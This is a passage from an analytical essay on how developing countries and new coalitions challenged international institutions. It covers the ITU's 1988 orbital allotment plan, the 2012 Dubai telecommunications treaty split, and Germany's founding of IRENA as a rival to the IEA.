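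Every ITU member has one vote. Plenipotentiary conferences amend the founding treaty and elect the officials, and radio conferences revise the Radio Regulations, a treaty that divides the radio spectrum among uses such as broadcasting, aviation and satellites. Governments that ratify these treaties agree to apply them and pass the necessary national laws, according to the ITU's guide to the rules for space. The ITU cannot issue fines. Delegates usually avoid votes, because a rule cannot protect others from interference by the largest spectrum users if those users reject it.

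### First come, first served

A satellite 35,786 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it appears still from the ground and a fixed antenna can point at it permanently. Every such satellite must sit on the same ring, the geostationary orbit. Satellites that use the same frequencies to serve the same region must also keep some distance apart, because an antenna aimed at one picks up a little of its neighbours' signal. With two degrees between satellites, the ring has 180 positions for each frequency band. A ground station in Kenya has a good view of only about 140 degrees of the ring, or 70 positions, and operators serving Europe, the Middle East and India want many of the same ones.

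The ITU's members originally shared out the orbit by registration. A government planning a satellite published its details through the ITU, negotiated with any government whose satellites might suffer interference, and then entered its frequencies in the ITU's Master Register. Later arrivals had to avoid interfering with those frequencies, which could mean lowering their power, narrowing their beams or accepting a worse position. Because owners replaced ageing satellites with new ones in the same place, an early registration could last indefinitely.

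Developing countries wanted a conference to plan in advance, giving every state an orbital position and some frequencies before it had a satellite to use them. They feared that the best positions would be gone by the time they could afford a launch. The United States preferred to keep the existing system. Wilson Dizard, an American communications specialist writing before the decisive conferences, said the system's flexibility had encouraged satellite networks to expand rapidly. He also pointed out that the developing countries were "the ITU majority". American officials argued that reserved positions would stand empty and that a plan would lock in the technology of its day. They could cite progress at home, where the regulator decided in 1983 to reduce the distance between satellites in the most popular band from four degrees to two.

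The developing countries had different stakes in this argument. Indonesia had operated its own satellite since 1976, and by 1985 India, Brazil, Mexico and the Arab League had launched theirs, so these governments had registrations of their own to protect.

### From Bogotá to the orbit conferences

The first challenge came from outside the ITU. Seven equatorial countries (Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire) met in Bogotá from 29 November to 3 December 1976, with Brazil as an observer, and claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Their *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), in the space law collection of Japan's space agency, JAXA, treats the orbit as a natural resource. The seven therefore invoked the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, adopted two years earlier, which affirms each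 state's sovereignty over its resources. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, they left the parts of the orbit above the open sea to the common heritage of mankind.

The seven equatorial countries' claim to the orbit above them failed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from appropriating outer space, and the seven could only reply that nobody had defined where outer space begins. No satellite operator asked for their permission. The claim also offered nothing to Egypt, India or most other developing countries, which would have had to ask Colombia or Kenya for an orbital position instead of registering one. *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002), which describes a new Colombian proposal on access to the orbit, reports that ITU conferences still had to debate the seven countries' declaration in the 1980s, but that nobody took it seriously.

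Unlike sovereignty, equitable access was a demand that every state without a satellite could support. At the 1979 World Administrative Radio Conference in Geneva, held to revise the Radio Regulations generally, developing countries won a resolution to hold a separate conference on the orbit to guarantee all countries equitable access in practice. The formal title of that separate conference included the word "planning". The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned afterwards that traditional American approaches to such conferences would probably no longer be enough.

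The plenipotentiary conference in Nairobi in 1982 then changed the ITU's founding treaty. The 1973 version had provided for equitable access according to countries' needs and "the technical facilities at their disposal", which favoured states that already had satellites. The Nairobi text, which Heather Hudson quotes, replaced those words with "the special needs of the developing countries and the geographical situation of particular countries". The equatorial states probably influenced the reference to geography, but they did not get the sovereignty they had claimed.

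The orbit conference met in two sessions, in 1985 and 1988. In 1985 the delegates compromised by agreeing to plan only a set of frequency bands that few satellites yet used, most of which the 1979 conference had opened to satellites, and to give every state at least one orbital position there. In the busy bands they would keep registration and improve the procedure for negotiating. The established operators therefore gave up almost nothing they were using. They also protected what they had begun to plan. The ITU's final acts of the 1988 session include a resolution on satellite networks notified in the planned bands between 8 August 1985, when the first session opened, and 5 October 1988.

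### What the 1988 plan gave each state

The plan covers the fixed-satellite service, which links ground stations at fixed points and carries telephone calls, data and television feeds. Each state's *allotment* consists of a nominal position on the orbit, 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction and a service area limited to its own territory. Kenya's position, for example, is at 78.2 degrees east, over the Indian Ocean. The plan's stated aim, in the treaty text published by the ITU, is to "guarantee in practice, for all countries, equitable access" to the orbit in these bands.

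| Direction | Planned bands | Bandwidth | Main bands left to registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite to ground | 4.5–4.8, 10.7–10.95 and 11.2–11.45 GHz | 800 MHz | 3.7–4.2 GHz, other parts of 10.95–12.75 GHz, and around 20 GHz |
| Ground to satellite | 6.725–7.025 and 12.75–13.25 GHz | 800 MHz | 5.925–6.425 GHz, 14–14.5 GHz, and around 30 GHz |

Most commercial satellites of the time used the bands in the last column. A separate plan, adopted for most of the world in 1977 and for the Americas in 1983, already reserved positions for satellites that broadcast television directly to homes.

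Before a state can transmit, its government must convert its allotment into an *assignment*, a recorded right for a particular satellite, by the procedure set out in the ITU's *The Fixed-Satellite Service Plan (Appendix 30B)* (2020). The government submits the technical details, and the ITU's radio office calculates which other states' entries the satellite would interfere with. Once the government has reached agreement with those states or changed its design, the office enters the assignment in a list. The satellite must be operating within eight years of the first submission, with up to three more if a launch fails. If the government misses the deadline, it loses the assignment, but the office restores the original allotment. A state can therefore fail repeatedly without losing its place, which was not possible under the registration system.

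The same procedure lets any state apply for an *additional system*, a satellite in the planned bands that does not use up the state's allotment and may serve other countries with their consent. This provision kept the reserved bands from going unused and also opened them to the established operators.

### Who used the reserved places

According to ITU (2023), only ten states had allotments in the converted category by May 2023, thirty-five years after the conference: Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. None of them belonged to the G77 at the time, Mexico having left in 1994. Additional systems were far more common. In the upper group of planned bands, the list held 126 satellite networks of all kinds. France had registered 28, including twelve for the operator Eutelsat, and Russia 19, including two for the Intersputnik organisation.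 India had four, Brazil three, Papua New Guinea two, and Laos, Malaysia, Venezuela and Vietnam one each. Ivory Coast had two on behalf of RASCOM, a pan-African satellite organisation.

Cost explains much of this. A geostationary satellite can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, launch and insure, and an allotment allows its owner to serve only one country. Burundi or Belize can rent capacity on another operator's satellite for far less. The plan's technical assumptions are also outdated, as its American critics predicted. It assumes ground antennas 5.5 metres across in the lower bands and 2.7 metres in the upper ones, much larger than the small dishes that shops, banks and clinics now use. In 2019 the members created an easier route for states with no satellite in the planned bands, including groups of neighbours that wanted to share one. By March 2025 no government had applied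 to use it, according to the ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025).

Even so, the fear behind the plan was reasonable. A conference paper published by Thailand's telecommunications regulator, the NBTC, described the unplanned bands as heavily used worldwide and increasingly hard for new operators to enter. This had made the planned bands more attractive, especially to developing countries and new operators, and by November 2013 governments had submitted 247 networks in those bands.

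As the planned bands filled, some of the allotments reserved for states lost value. Under the plan, the signal a state wants to receive should be 21 decibels stronger than all interference combined, a ratio of about 126 to 1. Most allotments still met or nearly met this standard in 2023, but Malawi's, in the upper bands, had fallen to minus 9 decibels at its worst-placed test point, where interference would be about eight times as strong as Malawi's own signal. The ITU attributes this to "implicit agreement". When another state proposed a satellite that would disturb an allotment, the rules counted the affected government as consenting if it did not answer a reminder within 30 days. A small ministry with nobody to read the ITU's technical circulars could thus agree to interference with its country's share without knowing it.

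The television plan deteriorated much further. In 2000 Kenya's entry had between 2.8 and 5.4 decibels of protection to spare. By 2023 it was 12.6 to 15.4 decibels short, leaving interference at roughly 18 to 35 times what the plan allows. The developing countries' votes helped again. In 2019 the members let states with badly degraded entries apply for new ones. Of 55 eligible states, 45 applied, 31 of them African, and in 2023 a radio conference put 41 of the new entries into the plan. The same conference stopped counting a state's silence as consent to serious damage to its television entry. It restricted the practice for the 1988 allotments, and their holders can now ask to have the damage undone. Two governments had done so successfully by March 2025.

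States that joined the ITU after 1988 had no allotment at first, but they can request one. By 2023 Serbia, Georgia, South Sudan and four others had applied. By 2025 only seven members still had none, including Eritrea, Tajikistan and Timor-Leste. Palestine, which is not a full member, also had none.

### Tonga and the value of filing early

The Pacific kingdom of Tonga made money from the orbit through first come, first served filing, the method that the coalition had fought. According to a Tongan presentation to the ITU, Tonga's government formed a company, Tongasat, in 1988 to file for orbital positions. Tongasat, filing outside the new plan, first claimed sixteen positions, far more than Tonga's 100,000 people could use, and settled for six after established operators protested. It then rented positions to foreign satellite companies.

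Some rivals saw Tonga's claims to satellite positions as speculation. By early 2003 Tonga had sought to use nine positions and had moved an old American-built satellite, renamed ESIAFI-1, to one of them. Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reports that sceptics suspected the satellite was a placeholder to stop the ITU from taking the position away. The sociologist Anthony van Fossen compares the business to flags of convenience, where shipowners register vessels in countries with light rules, and describes such ventures as using sovereignty to advance private interests. This makes it uncertain how much of the rent benefited ordinary Tongans. He also notes that Tongasat filled a number of its positions, so not all of its claims were empty.

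Others filed for satellites that they never built, which blocked orbital positions for other users. *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space* treats Tongasat and Iran's Zohreh satellites as cases of this practice. From 1997 the ITU's members required evidence such as the names of the manufacturer and the launch company, and later charged fees for processing filings. These rules made speculation harder for both rich and poor states, but a state with no satellite industry needs a foreign partner to satisfy them. In October 2023 the American company SpaceX filed through Tonga for a constellation of 29,988 satellites in low orbits, according to Peter de Selding's *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*. A small state's right to file still has a market value, although the company that can launch will probably get the larger share of any profit.

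### A development arm inside the agency

The 1982 Nairobi conference also made technical assistance to developing countries one of the ITU's three primary functions and set up an independent commission on telecommunications development, according to the ITU's *Plenipotentiary Conference (Nairobi, 1982)*. The commission, chaired by the British diplomat Donald Maitland, was to identify what held back telephone networks in poor countries and recommend remedies. It submitted its report in January 1985 (the ITU's *The Missing Link / Maitland Report*).

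*The Missing Link*, the report of the Independent Commission for World Wide Telecommunications Development, found that nine countries had three quarters of the world's 600 million telephones, and that Tokyo had more than the whole of Africa. The commission wanted almost everyone to be within easy reach of a telephone by the early twenty-first century. It asked governments and lenders to treat telecommunications as a condition of economic growth rather than a luxury, and proposed a centre to advise poor countries.

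The Centre for Telecommunications Development, which opened in 1986, depended on voluntary contributions and attracted few. In 1989 a plenipotentiary conference in Nice converted the ITU's technical cooperation department into the Telecommunication Development Bureau, a permanent part of the agency, according to the ITU's history of this work. A reform committee then recommended that the Bureau take over the Centre's functions and that development become one of three sectors, alongside radio and technical standards, each with an elected director and its own world conference (ITU). Governments adopted that structure in 1992. The majority had won a claim on the agency's regular budget for work that the Centre had relied on donations to fund.

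It is difficult to say how many telephones this produced. Poor countries did acquire them in the following decades, but mostly mobile ones, from private operators using equipment that Western and later Chinese firms had developed. The Bureau has contributed training, advice and help with regulation. Its staff teach spectrum management, for example, which is directly relevant to the missed reminders that damaged Malawi's allotment. The sector is still active: its most recent world conference, in Baku in 2025, adopted a new action plan, and the ITU's members planned financing for regional projects from 2026 to 2029 (ITU (2026)).

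### The split in Dubai

In December 2012 the ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a short 1988 treaty on how national networks exchange traffic and settle accounts. State telephone monopolies had written the treaty for one another, but governments had since privatised most of these monopolies, and mobile phones and the internet had changed the business. Nearly 1,600 delegates from 151 states brought 1,275 proposals, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed*.

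Developing countries were divided over the internet. Several governments, including Russia and China, wanted states to have a larger role in running it, while the United States and its allies wanted to leave it to the companies, engineers and private bodies that already ran it. The Hindu reported that many developing countries had a more practical concern, which was better and cheaper access. On the night of 12 December, the Emirati chair asked for a "sense of the room" on a resolution about the internet and then treated it as adopted, which angered the Western delegations. Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote on Internet Governance Resolution* (2012) reports that a vote the next day on states' non-discriminatory access to networks ended the search for agreement. Iran had called the vote, and the proposal passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions.

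Of the 144 states entitled to sign the treaty, 89 did. In 1988, 112 had signed on the spot. The United States, Japan and the members of the European Union did not sign, and neither did Kenya, Colombia, Costa Rica, India, Peru, the Philippines and Malawi, all of them in the G77. Brazil, China, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa signed, as did Russia, South Korea and Mexico from outside the group. Not signing did not always mean opposition, since many delegations said they had to consult their capitals first. Still, the bloc that had stayed united over the orbit split over the internet. States without satellites had little to lose from reserved orbital positions, but governments that hoped to attract internet companies had reason to avoid a treaty that the companies' home countries rejected.

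The conference left two treaties in force. States that accepted the 2012 text have applied it among themselves since 1 January 2015. The 1988 text still governs relations between any two states if either refused the 2012 text, as the ITU's *The treaty signing process explained* sets out. A signatory that sent no decision by the end of 2017 counted as having consented. The new provisions cover matters such as clear prices for mobile roaming, access for people with disabilities, electronic waste and cooperation against spam. They changed little for the states that refused, whose companies exchange traffic under commercial contracts that neither text displaced.

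Opinions differ about how dangerous the treaty was. The digital rights group Access Now acknowledged in its *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) that delegates had left out the proposals most threatening to an open internet, but warned that some of the remaining provisions might legitimise more government control. Richard Hill, who had led the conference's secretariat team on substantive issues, rejected the criticism in an article summarised in Intellectual Property Watch's *Criticism of the 2012 ITRs Not Valid, Says Former Senior ITU Official* (2013). Hill had helped to prepare the conference and was hardly neutral, but the treaty's mild provisions give his view some support.

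The two groups remain divided. An expert group met four times in 2017 and 2018 without settling the matter (ITU (2018)). In its comments on that group's draft report, the Russian Federation (2017) called having two versions a legal conflict that members needed to resolve. A later group received papers from nine European states, from Ghana, which supported revision, and jointly from Egypt and Saudi Arabia (ITU). In January 2026 Belarus, Tajikistan and the RCC, the post-Soviet states' communications organisation, were still proposing a revision and a new conference, according to the RCC (2026). States have meanwhile brought newer disputes to the agency, over AI standards and over "New IP", an internet design from the Chinese company Huawei, among other things.

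The outcomes for the orbit and the internet differed mostly because the incumbents had more to lose by refusing an agreement on the orbit. A satellite operator that ignored the Radio Regulations would have had a weak claim to protection from interference, and it could not sell services in a country whose government refused to license its ground stations. The developing countries also asked for bands that were nearly empty, so the incumbents gave up little by agreeing. In Dubai, the incumbents could refuse without losing much, because the 1988 treaty remained in force for them and the internet ran on standards written elsewhere. The majority had nothing to withhold from countries that rejected the text it adopted.

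### The four tests

| Result | Adoption on paper | Change in incumbents' rules | Material gain for members | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá Declaration, 1976 | Seven states, outside the ITU | None | None | Claim never recognised |
| Equitable access clause, 1982 | In the ITU's founding treaty | Yes, wording favouring satellite owners removed | None directly | Principle still in force |
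| Orbital allotments, 1988 | In the binding Radio Regulations | Yes, but only in little-used bands | A permanent reserved place, seldom used by poor states | In force, repaired in 2019 and 2023 |
| Development sector, 1989–1992 | In the founding treaty | Yes, a third sector with its own director and conference | Training, advice and modest projects | Active, with financing planned to 2029 |
| Dubai treaty, 2012 | 89 of 144 states | None for those that refused | Minor consumer provisions | In force among its parties, disputed since |

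The allotment plan passes the second test more clearly than anything in the New International Economic Order, because the order of events is on record. Developing countries demanded equitable access, the 1979 conference scheduled negotiations on it, and the rules changed in 1988. The plan's material value is harder to judge. Most states have never used their allotments, which reserve access for them in case they need it later. Keeping the allotments has taken staff time to answer letters from the ITU.

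## What did the International Renewable Energy Agency achieve, and whom was it built against?

IRENA's founders were insiders, unlike the states that won reserved places in orbit, which had come late to the field and had little to bargain with except their votes. Germany led the effort, with support from Denmark and Spain, and all three were founding members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), the body they were challenging. Rich oil importers created the IEA in the 1970s, after OPEC's price rises, and it admits only developed countries to full membership. Governments and companies now rely on its forecasts of how much energy the world will use and from which sources.

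Many developing countries followed Germany's lead. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)* (2026), the official list of members, lists 75 states as signing the statute in Bonn on 26 January 2009, 27 of them African. The United States, Japan, Britain, Canada and Russia did not sign that day, and neither did China, India, Brazil, Mexico or South Africa.

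### Hermann Scheer's campaign

The idea of a renewable energy agency was older than IRENA. A UN conference in Nairobi discussed alternative energy in 1981, but a proposal for a special energy body within the World Bank was shelved after the Reagan administration opposed it. In 1990 Hermann Scheer, a Social Democrat in the German parliament, called for an International Solar Energy Agency. He took the idea to the UN secretary-general, the US Senate and the European Commission, but none of them took it up. He tried again in 2001 with a memorandum proposing IRENA. His party included the proposal in its 2002 election programme, and the Greens backed it. The two parties stayed in government, and in their coalition agreement that October they promised to launch the agency.

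The promise went unfulfilled for years. At the UN's Johannesburg summit in 2002, Germany failed to get a strong resolution on renewable energy. It held a conference in Bonn in 2004, where 154 governments unanimously adopted a declaration that did not mention IRENA. Scheer blamed the search for consensus, as well as the UN organisations and the World Bank, which he thought were protecting their own areas of responsibility. In January 2007 Germany stopped waiting for reluctant governments and appointed three special ambassadors to win support one government at a time. IRENA's statute needed only 25 ratifications, compared with 90 for the Common Fund for Commodities, and it entered into force on 8 July 2010, less than eighteen months after the signing.

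### Why the founders did not reform the IEA

Founding an agency takes money, staff and years of negotiation, so theorists of international institutions expect governments to adapt the bodies they already have. The International Energy Agency (IEA) had run a working party on renewables since 1982 and a renewable energy unit since 1999. It could also host a new body, as it did at about the time the International Renewable Energy Agency was founded, when the G8 and several emerging economies set up an energy efficiency partnership at the IEA's Paris headquarters. The partnership had its own budget and did not have to answer to the IEA's governing board. In *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance*, Van de Graaf (2013) asked why renewable energy did not get the same arrangement.

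Van de Graaf's explanation starts with institutional capture, in which some states or interest groups can decide who benefits and who bears the burdens, and nobody else seems able to change it. The belief that an institution is captured matters because domestic interest groups and parties who hold it press their government to act. The dissatisfied states must also be able to create a new body by themselves, which the Maldives, for example, could not do if it were unhappy with the UN climate convention. And they must think that a new body is the best remedy. A government in this position founds a rival and keeps its seat in the old institution, a strategy Van de Graaf calls hedging.

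The IEA's forecasts gave its critics their best evidence of capture. In 1998 the agency projected 47.7 gigawatts of wind power worldwide by 2020, and the world reached that level in 2004. In 2002 it raised the projection to 104 gigawatts, which the world passed in 2008. The Energy Watch Group, an alliance of politicians and scientists based in Germany, accused the IEA of blocking a switch to renewables. Two large errors in the same direction made the accusation believable in Berlin, though they do not prove bias, because a cautious model that extends past trends will also miss an industry that doubles every few years. IRENA's founders also had a commercial interest, since seven of the ten largest makers of wind turbines in 2007 were German, Danish or Spanish.

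Reforming the IEA would have required the consent of members who liked it as it was. Proposals to change its governance or spend more on renewables all failed, and William Ramsay, its former deputy head, told Van de Graaf that the agency had pushed IRENA back two or three times. A new agency needed only the consent of the states that joined it, so it could look easier than reform despite the start-up costs. It could also admit and help countries that wanted support with their first solar or wind projects. Most of them could not join the IEA, which had little experience of training officials in poor countries.

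One member state's representative told Van de Graaf that the founders had never seriously considered reforming the IEA, whether for practical or ideological reasons. If so, they gave up on the easier route without seriously trying it, which weakens the account, because Morse and Keohane's sequence begins with failed reform. Claude Mandil, who headed the IEA from 2003 to 2007, also rejected the founders' premise, arguing that an agency devoted to one kind of energy becomes a lobbyist for it, and that renewables are a means to energy security and a stable climate rather than an end. Van de Graaf himself says that a single case can make his theory plausible but cannot establish it.

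### How the agency ended up in Abu Dhabi

Germany expected to host IRENA's headquarters in Bonn, and Scheer hoped to be its first head. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), an oil exporter and OPEC member, outbid Germany. It offered $136 million over six years, compared with Germany's $11 million. The Abu Dhabi Fund for Development would also provide $50 million a year for seven years for projects in poor countries. UAE diplomats lobbied governments, especially African ones, and the UAE was the first state to ratify the statute, on 18 June 2009. Germany was the sixth. Later that month the signatories chose Abu Dhabi and elected a French official, Hélène Pelosse, as interim director-general. Bonn received a centre for innovation and technology, and Vienna a liaison office.

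*Regime Complexity and Overlapping Information* (Miyano 2022) describes the choice of Abu Dhabi as a concession to the United States, which had opposed the agency, and says that the statute was signed afterwards. But the first 75 states signed five months before the choice. The choice may still be linked to the American signature, since the United States signed on 29 June 2009, along with Japan, Australia, eight Pacific island states and several others. Van de Graaf quotes a simpler motive, that joining was "a fairly inexpensive way" for the new Obama administration to look different from its predecessor on climate.

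The statute defines renewable energy as bioenergy, geothermal, hydropower, ocean, solar and wind energy, which excludes nuclear power. Some German officials suspected that France wanted the top post to turn IRENA into a promoter of all low-carbon energy, including nuclear. Once in the post, Pelosse instead declared on the agency's website that she opposed nuclear power and carbon capture. A member of the agency's administrative committee counted this declaration among her mistakes.

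The agency nearly ran out of money in its first full year. Its budget for 2010 was $14 million, but by June it had received about $5 million and had to freeze spending. Several governments, including the United States and Japan, withheld promised money because they distrusted Pelosse's accounting. She resigned that October and accused the UAE of forcing her out, searching her baggage and bugging her phone. The UAE, an oil exporter, then kept the agency running by covering most of the shortfall, even though German campaigners had started the project to escape the fossil fuel industry's influence.

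### Members, votes and money

Van de Graaf's second prediction was that states that opposed a rival body would join once it looked likely to last, because outsiders have no say in how it develops. IRENA's membership supports this prediction. The United States joined in 2011, Britain in 2012, China in 2014, Russia in 2015 and Canada in 2019. By 2021 all 28 countries that had belonged to the IEA in 2013 were also IRENA members. Scheer complained shortly before his death in 2010 that some governments had joined mainly to influence the programme while expecting little from renewables.

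IRENA had 171 members in January 2026, including the European Union (IRENA, 2026). Madagascar and Syria have since joined, and Syria attended its first Council meeting as a member in October (Hammoud, 2026, *Syria attends IRENA Council meeting for first time since joining agency*). Brazil applied in 2018 but has not completed its accession.

Each member has one vote in the Assembly, and a substantive decision fails if more than two members object, so three small states can block a decision that the other 168 support. The founders had left the UN process to escape consensus, but the statute they wrote requires something close to it. IRENA's decisions do not bind its members, so a blocked decision matters less than it would in the ITU.

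The agency is small. It has 93 core posts, and its core budget for 2024 and 2025 together was $64.8 million, according to IRENA's *Proposed Work Programme and Budget for 2026-2027* (2025). Members' dues supplied $44.8 million of that budget, Germany paid $10.9 million for the Bonn centre, and the UAE paid $9.1 million for running costs, meetings and computing.

### What the agency does

IRENA is best known for its figures on how much renewable capacity each country has, what new wind and solar plants cost, and how many people work in the industry, which was at least 16.2 million in 2023. The cost figures matter most when prices fall quickly, because a minister who relies on five-year-old figures may overpay for a solar plant or not order one.

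The agency also advises individual governments on policy and law, trains officials and tries to match projects with investors. In 2025 the consultancy IOD PARC evaluated this work for IRENA, using documents, surveys and interviews with members, partners and staff. The findings appear in IRENA's *Medium-term Strategy 2023-2027* (2025). Countries with young renewable industries valued the training and policy advice, while those with established industries made more use of the cost data. Several people consulted doubted that IRENA should arrange finance, which development banks are better equipped to do. Many thought it had pulled back from work in individual countries, and some of its advice duplicated that of other organisations.

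The evaluators called the agency's impact "catalytic but indirect" and found the strongest evidence in national policy and legal reforms, though they could rarely attribute a result to IRENA alone. Most of their sources worked with or for the agency, and such people tend to think well of it. The evaluation is therefore better evidence that members find IRENA useful than that it has increased solar power in any country.

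IRENA's clearest influence on a global text came in December 2023, when governments at the COP28 climate conference in Dubai called for tripling the world's renewable power capacity by 2030. IRENA says that its scenario for limiting warming to 1.5°C was the intellectual basis for that target, and in early 2024 the conference presidency, held by the UAE, made the agency responsible for tracking progress. The IEA had also recommended tripling capacity in the months before the conference, so delegates had two sources for the number. The UAE hosted both the conference and IRENA, which must have helped the agency to be heard.

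The goal does not bind any individual government. According to IRENA's *Annual Report of the Director-General* (2025), the world added a record 582 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2024 and had 4,443 gigawatts by the end of the year. Reaching the target of about 11,200 gigawatts would take some 1,100 gigawatts a year from 2025 to 2030, nearly double the record. In October 2026 the agency's head, Francesco La Camera, said that even a tripling might not be enough to meet climate goals (CNA's *Tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030 may still not be enough* (2026)).

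IRENA competes over measurement and advice, that is, over which figures a finance ministry trusts and which future it plans for. This is not standard-setting in the technical sense. The test methods for solar panels and the design rules for wind turbines come mainly from the International Electrotechnical Commission, an older body made up of national committees, with which IRENA does not compete.

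### How the IEA responded

The IEA publicly opposed IRENA before it was founded. Afterwards the two agencies began to cooperate, and they now run a joint database of national renewable energy policies. In 2017 Germany, which then chaired the G20, asked both for a study of how to cut carbon emissions from energy. They published one report but could not agree on all of it. They jointly signed the first and last of its four chapters, but the second contained only the IEA's findings and the third only IRENA's. The two expected similar total energy demand, but IRENA relied more on renewables to cut emissions. The political scientists Benjamin Faude and Julia Fuss have compared IRENA with other new bodies to find out when such rivalry leads to coordination.

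The IEA itself also changed. It gave China, India and other countries outside the OECD an association status short of membership, and it did more work on climate change and renewables. Former officials told Miyano, then a doctoral candidate at Princeton, that criticism of the IEA and the founding of IRENA had put pressure on the agency. But renewable energy was booming, so the IEA would probably have paid it more attention anyway. Miyano tried to separate the effects of the pressure and the boom by comparing the IEA's publications with those of organisations that did not compete with IRENA.

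In her theory, the effect of competition on information depends on how soon readers can check it. They can soon check a report on last year's solar installations, so an agency that leaves out what its rival publishes loses credibility. Competition should therefore make the older agency report more facts about renewables. Readers cannot check a projection for 2030 for many years, so competition should also push the older agency's long-range projections towards the wishes of its largest funder, whose support it now has to compete for. The IEA's largest funder was the United States.

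Miyano tested the first prediction with a statistical model that estimates how much of a document deals with each of twelve topics, such as solar and wind. She applied it to the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* and a similar report by the US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA). Around 2008 to 2010, the share of text about solar and wind rose markedly in the IEA's report but stayed low in the EIA's. The two reports covered coal, oil and gas in similar proportions throughout. This is reasonable evidence that the IEA changed for reasons that did not affect the EIA, but weaker evidence that IRENA was the reason, because the rise began before IRENA published its first policy report in 2011. Either the prospect of a rival or embarrassment over the wind forecasts may have been enough to change the IEA's coverage.

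For the second prediction, Miyano compared projections of the share of renewables in the world's energy supply in 2030. She weighted the EIA's and OPEC's projections so that their combination resembled the IEA's before 2010, then measured how far the IEA departed from that combination afterwards. By 2015 the IEA's main projection was 5.45 percentage points lower.

That figure could have another explanation. Suppose the IEA expected 18 per cent both before and after 2010, while the others moved from 12 to 17 per cent. The method would show a negative effect of five points on the IEA, even though its projection had not changed and was still the highest. Something similar happened between 2007 and 2017, when the IEA's projections hardly changed while the EIA and OPEC started from much lower figures and raised them. Miyano acknowledges that the IEA began higher. Her result may therefore reflect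 two fossil-fuel-minded organisations correcting their earlier pessimism. The study also contains more direct evidence for her view. By 2015 the Norwegian oil company Statoil expected a larger share of renewables than the IEA projected in any of its scenarios.

Miyano also looked at how American officials used the IEA's work, in a collection of US government documents from 2003 to 2020, of which 2,642 mentioned the IEA and 195 mentioned IRENA. From 2010 onwards, passages citing the IEA dealt with oil and gas more often, by about six percentage points. The American shale boom began in the same years and could explain much of this. When she allowed for shale as a separate topic, the pattern persisted but was weaker.

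### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from a list of international bodies that included IRENA (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The State Department gave the same reasons for leaving all of them, including waste, poor management and redundancy, and called them "captured by the interests of actors advancing their own agendas" (pv magazine, *US withdraws from IRENA*, 2026). German campaigners had said much the same of the IEA. A government can easily make this charge against any agency whose purpose it dislikes, which is one reason to look for evidence beyond the accusation before accepting Van de Graaf's theory in other cases.

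Under IRENA's rules, a member must give formal notice to withdraw. The withdrawal takes effect at the end of that year, and the member still owes that year's dues. Four days after the memorandum, La Camera told reporters that IRENA had received no formal notice and that the United States remained a full member with the duty to pay, according to the Indonesian news agency ANTARA. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)*, updated after Syria joined in July 2026, showed no American renunciation.

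The United States had already failed to pay its $5 million for 2025, and an unnamed source did not expect it to pay for 2026, according to Semafor's *Trump dents budget of Abu Dhabi-based renewable energy agency*. The source put the shortfall at 22 per cent of the operating budget. Five million dollars is about 22 per cent of a year's dues from all members, but nearer 15 per cent of the core budget, which also includes German and Emirati payments. IRENA stopped hiring senior staff and filled gaps with interns and junior recruits. This came at a bad time because the agency limits how long its staff may serve, and 21 of them must leave in 2026 and 2027, the most since its founding.

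By the autumn, no other large member had followed the United States in leaving. The Assembly adopted a programme and budget for 2026–27 days after the memorandum, and the Council began to choose La Camera's successor later that month. Togo's representative, the Council's vice-chair, spoke of testing times, according to IRENA's *Report of the additional meeting of the Council* (2026). The withdrawal will probably make IRENA more dependent on the UAE and Germany, which were already funding nearly a third of its core budget.

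The United States also put pressure on the IEA. Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States might leave the agency too unless it reformed its approach to climate issues. German campaigners had attacked the IEA as a fossil fuel lobby, but its largest funder now considered it too concerned with the climate. This fits the view that the IEA has shifted since 2009, although American policy has also shifted a long way.

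### The four tests

| Result | Adoption on paper | Change in incumbents' rules | Material gain for members | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself, 2009 | 75 first-day signatures, 171 members by 2026 | None in the IEA's treaty | Data, training and policy advice, hard to value | In force since 2010, now losing its largest payer of dues |
| The IEA's reporting and partnerships | No text | More coverage of solar and wind, association for China and India; IRENA's part uncertain | Better information, a limited voice for non-members | Joint database still running |
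| Tripling goal, 2023 | Adopted at COP28 | None binding | None directly | Runs to 2030, progress too slow |

IRENA passes the first test more easily than any instrument of the New International Economic Order, partly because joining commits a government to so little. It does worse on the second test than the orbit coalition, which can point to amended treaty articles. The IEA changed what it published and whom it worked with, but its founding members kept control of it.

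The material gains differed by member. Poor countries got an energy agency in which they have a vote, along with advice and training that the IEA had not been set up to give them. The UAE got the first major international organisation headquartered in the Middle East. Germany, which had done most of the work, got neither the headquarters nor the top post, and still pays more than $5 million a year for the centre in Bonn.

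## What happened when a rising power, and not a coalition of poor states, did the challenging?

China kept more control over the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) than Germany did over IRENA. It proposed the bank, hosts it in Beijing and contributes more money to it than any other member.

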